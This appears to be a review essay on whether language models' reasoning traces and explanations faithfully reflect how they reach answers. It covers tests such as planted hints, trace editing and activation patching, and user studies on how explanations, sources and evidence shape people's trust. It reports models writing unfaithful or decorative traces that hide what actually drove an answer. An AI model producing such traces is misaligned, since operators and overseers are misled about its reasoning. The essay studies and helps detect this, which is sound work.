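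The test measures only whether a model omits the hint, and a model that omits it may still describe its other reasons accurately. The score also depends on who or what decides whether a trace mentions the hint, a problem that *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) examines. Planted hints are artificial, but *Lie to Me* cites a study that found unfaithful traces to be frequent in ordinary use as well.

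### Editing the trace

Other tests check whether the model's answer depended on its trace. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes that information can take from the prompt to the answer, one through the trace and one that bypasses it. If the information bypasses the trace, the trace may look sensible and match the answer without having produced it.

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four ways to find out:

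- Ask for the answer before the model has written its reasoning.
- Insert a mistake into the trace.
- Reword the trace without changing its meaning.
- Replace the trace with meaningless filler.

If the answer stays the same after the first, second or fourth change, the model probably did not depend on the content of the trace. If rewording the trace changes the answer, something other than the trace's meaning affected the answer.

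*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether individual reasoning steps were necessary for the answer in 16 leading models of early 2026. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary, and the paper calls such reasoning decorative. The share varied by model and task. It was 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on school mathematics, but only 1.4% for Grok-4 in its reasoning mode when judging whether film reviews were positive. The paper attributes the better results of OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1 to reinforcement learning, but models from different companies also differ in many other ways.

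A trace can score low without being false. A model may not need written steps to recognise a hostile film review. Two steps can also each be enough without the other, as ward B and low blood pressure are for a patient with high lactate. Deleting either step leaves the alarm on, so both would look decorative, even though deleting them together would turn it off.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found reasoning traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to reach the answer, and other work showing that models can go on writing long after they have settled on an answer. An operator should therefore rely least on the trace when the question was easy for the model, even if the trace is long and careful.

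### Intervening inside the model

A third approach compares what drives the answer with what drives the explanation. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, used activation patching, which needs three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model receives the original question, and the researchers record its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for each word.
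2. In the corrupted run, they replace a few words so that the correct answer changes.
3. In the patched run, they repeat the corrupted run but copy in one activation from the clean run.

The effect of that activation is

p(output in the patched run) − p(output in the corrupted run),

where p is the probability of the model's original output. A large effect means that this activation alone does much to restore the output. The researchers repeat the patching at each layer and for each word from the replaced words onwards, once for the answer and once for the explanation. They then calculate the cosine similarity between the two sets of effects. It is 1 if the effects have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common.

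Suppose, as an invented case, that there are only three effects, for lactate, ward and blood pressure. If the effects on the answer and on the explanation are both (1, 1, 0), the score is 1. If the explanation depends on lactate and blood pressure instead, the effects on it are (1, 0, 1) and the score is 0.5.

The measure does not take into account what the explanation means, so a high score does not show that the explanation is true. The sentence "being on ward B made no difference" could depend heavily on the words "ward B" in the notes, and so score well even if it is false.

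Yeo and colleagues tested six versions of Google's Gemma 2, in three sizes, each with and without the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. They used 100 questions from each of three tasks. The chat version scored higher than the raw version of the same size in all nine comparisons, but the chat versions' scores were only between 0.11 and 0.51.

Yeo and colleagues also compared faithfulness with plausibility on two of the tasks and found that the two rose together. The larger chat models tended to do best on both. This suggests that developers need not always give up one to get the other, but the study covered only six models, and Yeo and colleagues urge caution. The plausibility ratings came from another language model, GPT-4o, not from people. One of the six rating questions was whether the explanation accurately reflected the model's decision-making, which GPT-4o had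 no access to.

The correlation is also of little use to an operator, who normally works with one model. It suggests that better models give more convincing and more faithful explanations on average, but does not show that the more convincing of two explanations from the same model is the more faithful one.

Researchers are now trying to locate the point where a reasoning trace goes wrong. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) follows information through the model's layers as it writes each word, and compares the pattern with those of traces known to be faithful or unfaithful. Such tools need access to the model's internals, so they suit developers rather than operators such as nurses. They may also be weakest where operators most need them, since *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* reports in its subtitle that metric-based detection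 "fails where models are wrong".

### Five ways to present an answer

Even an unfaithful text might help people notice a wrong answer, for instance if it contained an obvious mistake. Palod and colleagues tested this with five groups of 25 people who had finished high school. Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. People earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Few could solve the problems unaided.

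One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the trace, a summary of it, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against it.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of wrong answers among those that people judged correct. An operator may care more about the share of wrong answers that people accepted, which can be calculated from the same figures. When people saw only the answer, they judged 57.3% of answers correct, and 47.3% of those were wrong. Wrong answers that people accepted therefore made up 27.1% of all answers. Since half of all the answers were wrong, people accepted 54.2% of the wrong ones.

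| Shown with the problem | Judged correct | False trust | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 57.3% | 47.3% | 54.2% | 60.4% | 6 |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 54.0% | 75.0% | 21 |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 43.6% | 51.0% | 66.0% | 15 |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% | 74.0% | 16 |
| Two-sided explanation | 57.3% | 40.9% | 46.9% | 67.7% | 21 |

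The paper's summary does not match this table. It says that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers, right or wrong, and that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. But people who saw the trace accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw the answer alone, and they accepted many more right ones. They also told right answers from wrong ones as well as the two-sided group did. The paper also states that traces significantly increased false trust, although false trust was highest with the answer alone. It acknowledges this in a footnote and attributes it to people's limited knowledge of the subjects.

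The significance tests do not support the claim, because they compare each group only with the two-sided group and never compare the trace with the answer alone. For wrong answers, a rough calculation from the table gives that comparison a margin of error of about ±14 percentage points, so the trace could have been moderately harmful or moderately helpful.

The two-sided explanation has some support. People who saw it judged answers more accurately than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032), and they accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw the one-sided explanation (p = 0.017). They did not accept significantly fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.156). The first two differences were the only significant results in twelve tests of people's judgements. If the tests were independent, at least one significant result would occur by chance nearly half the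 time.

The two-sided explanation resembles Miller's 2023 proposal to show evidence on both sides, except that the AI still gives its answer. Its value depends on how often the AI is wrong. If R1 had been right nine times in ten and people had still accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, they would have judged 72% of answers correctly with the trace and 66% with arguments on both sides. They would have judged 90% correctly by accepting every answer.

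In the clearest result, people said that 83% of the one-sided explanations had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with only 57% of the traces. Yet a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the one-sided explanations. It received only the problem, R1's answer and an instruction to explain why that answer was correct, so it had no information about how R1 reached it.

People seem to have benefited most from the traces they found unhelpful. When they found a trace helpful, they judged 87% of the answers to be correct, and their judgments were right 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they judged 36% to be correct and were right 67% of the time. A confused trace may be a sign that the answer is wrong, and a tidy summary could hide that sign. This comparison is only suggestive, because people chose their own ratings and harder problems may produce both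 worse traces and wrong answers.

### Making the explanation more persuasive

If readable reasons mainly persuade, more persuasive wording might do more harm. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people. Each person made 20 predictions, either about whether a student would pass a course or about whether someone earned more than a certain income. GPT-4o supplied either a prediction alone or one with an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

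The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. Neutral explanations led people to follow the AI significantly more often than the prediction alone did. The somewhat persuasive style had a similar but weaker effect, and the extreme style seemed to lose some of this effect, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. The researchers had expected each increase in persuasiveness to raise reliance and lower accuracy, but neither happened.

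A later analysis of the data suggests that following the AI more did not help because much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. About 30% of people beat the AI's accuracy when they saw the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation, compared with about 23% in the two groups given persuasive explanations, but the difference was not significant. The safest conclusion is that even a neutral paragraph makes people follow an AI more without improving their decisions. Bansal and colleagues had found much the same with older kinds of explanation.

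### Sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effect of an explanation from that of links to sources. They asked 308 people eight factual questions and showed them a response to each from an invented AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Its explanations gave details supporting the answer but did not describe how the model had reached it. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer, so the wrong answers often sounded more likely than the right ones.

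| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, which is what an operator needs. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the protection against wrong answers.

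Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link, and only 45 used the links every time they were available. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% of those who had links but ignored them. The people who clicked may simply have been more careful. Most of them still accepted the wrong answer, although the links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. Sources also made people more confident, and several wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. Links to poor pages could therefore mislead people who don't open them.

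People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. They accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so the difference may partly reflect the questions themselves. In one of the three, Theta stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. The difference is still a reason for developers not to remove contradictions from explanations, and to mark them where possible. The 70% acceptance rate also shows that many readers miss a contradiction, or see it and accept the answer anyway.

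### Evidence on the same screen

People are more likely to check evidence if they do not have to leave the page. In Warren, Shklovski and colleagues' *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people assessed an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims. They could click to open two evidence documents on the same screen, and they chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

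Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Participants reported using the evidence in 68% of their decisions and the AI's explanation in 52%. They used 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference to this.

Warren and colleagues conclude that evidence lets people assess an AI's output whichever explanation they see. The design cannot fully prove this, because every group had the evidence. The results are also not directly comparable with those for Theta, because participants could choose "do more research" without penalty, whereas Theta's users had to commit to an answer. Participants were also told to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable.

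In the two groups given explanations, 55% and 57% of people opened every document, compared with 83% in the group without them. Skipping documents saves time if the explanation is right, but it leaves fewer people able to notice if the explanation is wrong.

An explanation can still help a reader who also has the evidence. In one example, the claim was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as was used to build it. The AI correctly rated the claim false, but when explaining its uncertainty, it cited the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" as support for the claim. Those words came from a headline denying that a professor had said this, so anyone who opened the document could see the misreading. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

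The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and people tried to guess the sources' quality from the style of the text. Some treated statistics as a sign of a respectable source. A display should name its sources, because readers will otherwise judge them by weaker signs such as these.

### What an operator can check

An operator can check the facts in an explanation against sources outside the model. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One question asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer at first but corrected it after checking a source. For the hospital's language model, a link from "lactate is high" to the laboratory result and the time of the test would let the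 operator make the same kind of check.

Asking the model to say more is a weaker check. When participants returned to the same questions with follow-up prompts, they changed their answers in only three of 47 cases, while their confidence rose in 19 and fell in eight. Follow-up questions work better when they target a specific doubt. ChatGPT gave one participant two different years for Tesla's first car, and the participant reached the right answer by questioning each fact in turn.

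Long answers are easier to check one step at a time. A false step is a good reason to doubt the conclusion, although the conclusion may still be right, as the title *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* suggests. Confirming that a step is true doesn't show that the model used it. For example, a nurse can confirm that a patient's lactate is high, but not that the model used that value or that it ignored a remark from the previous shift.

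To find out whether the remark affected the model's answer, someone has to delete it and run the model again. Developers should do this for many patients before hospitals use the system, starting with the things most likely to sway the model improperly, such as a colleague's opinion, the ward or the order of the notes. The nurse's screen could also have a button that reruns the model on a single patient's notes without a chosen sentence. Because language models can give different answers to the same notes, the system would need to run both versions several times before attributing a change to the missing sentence.
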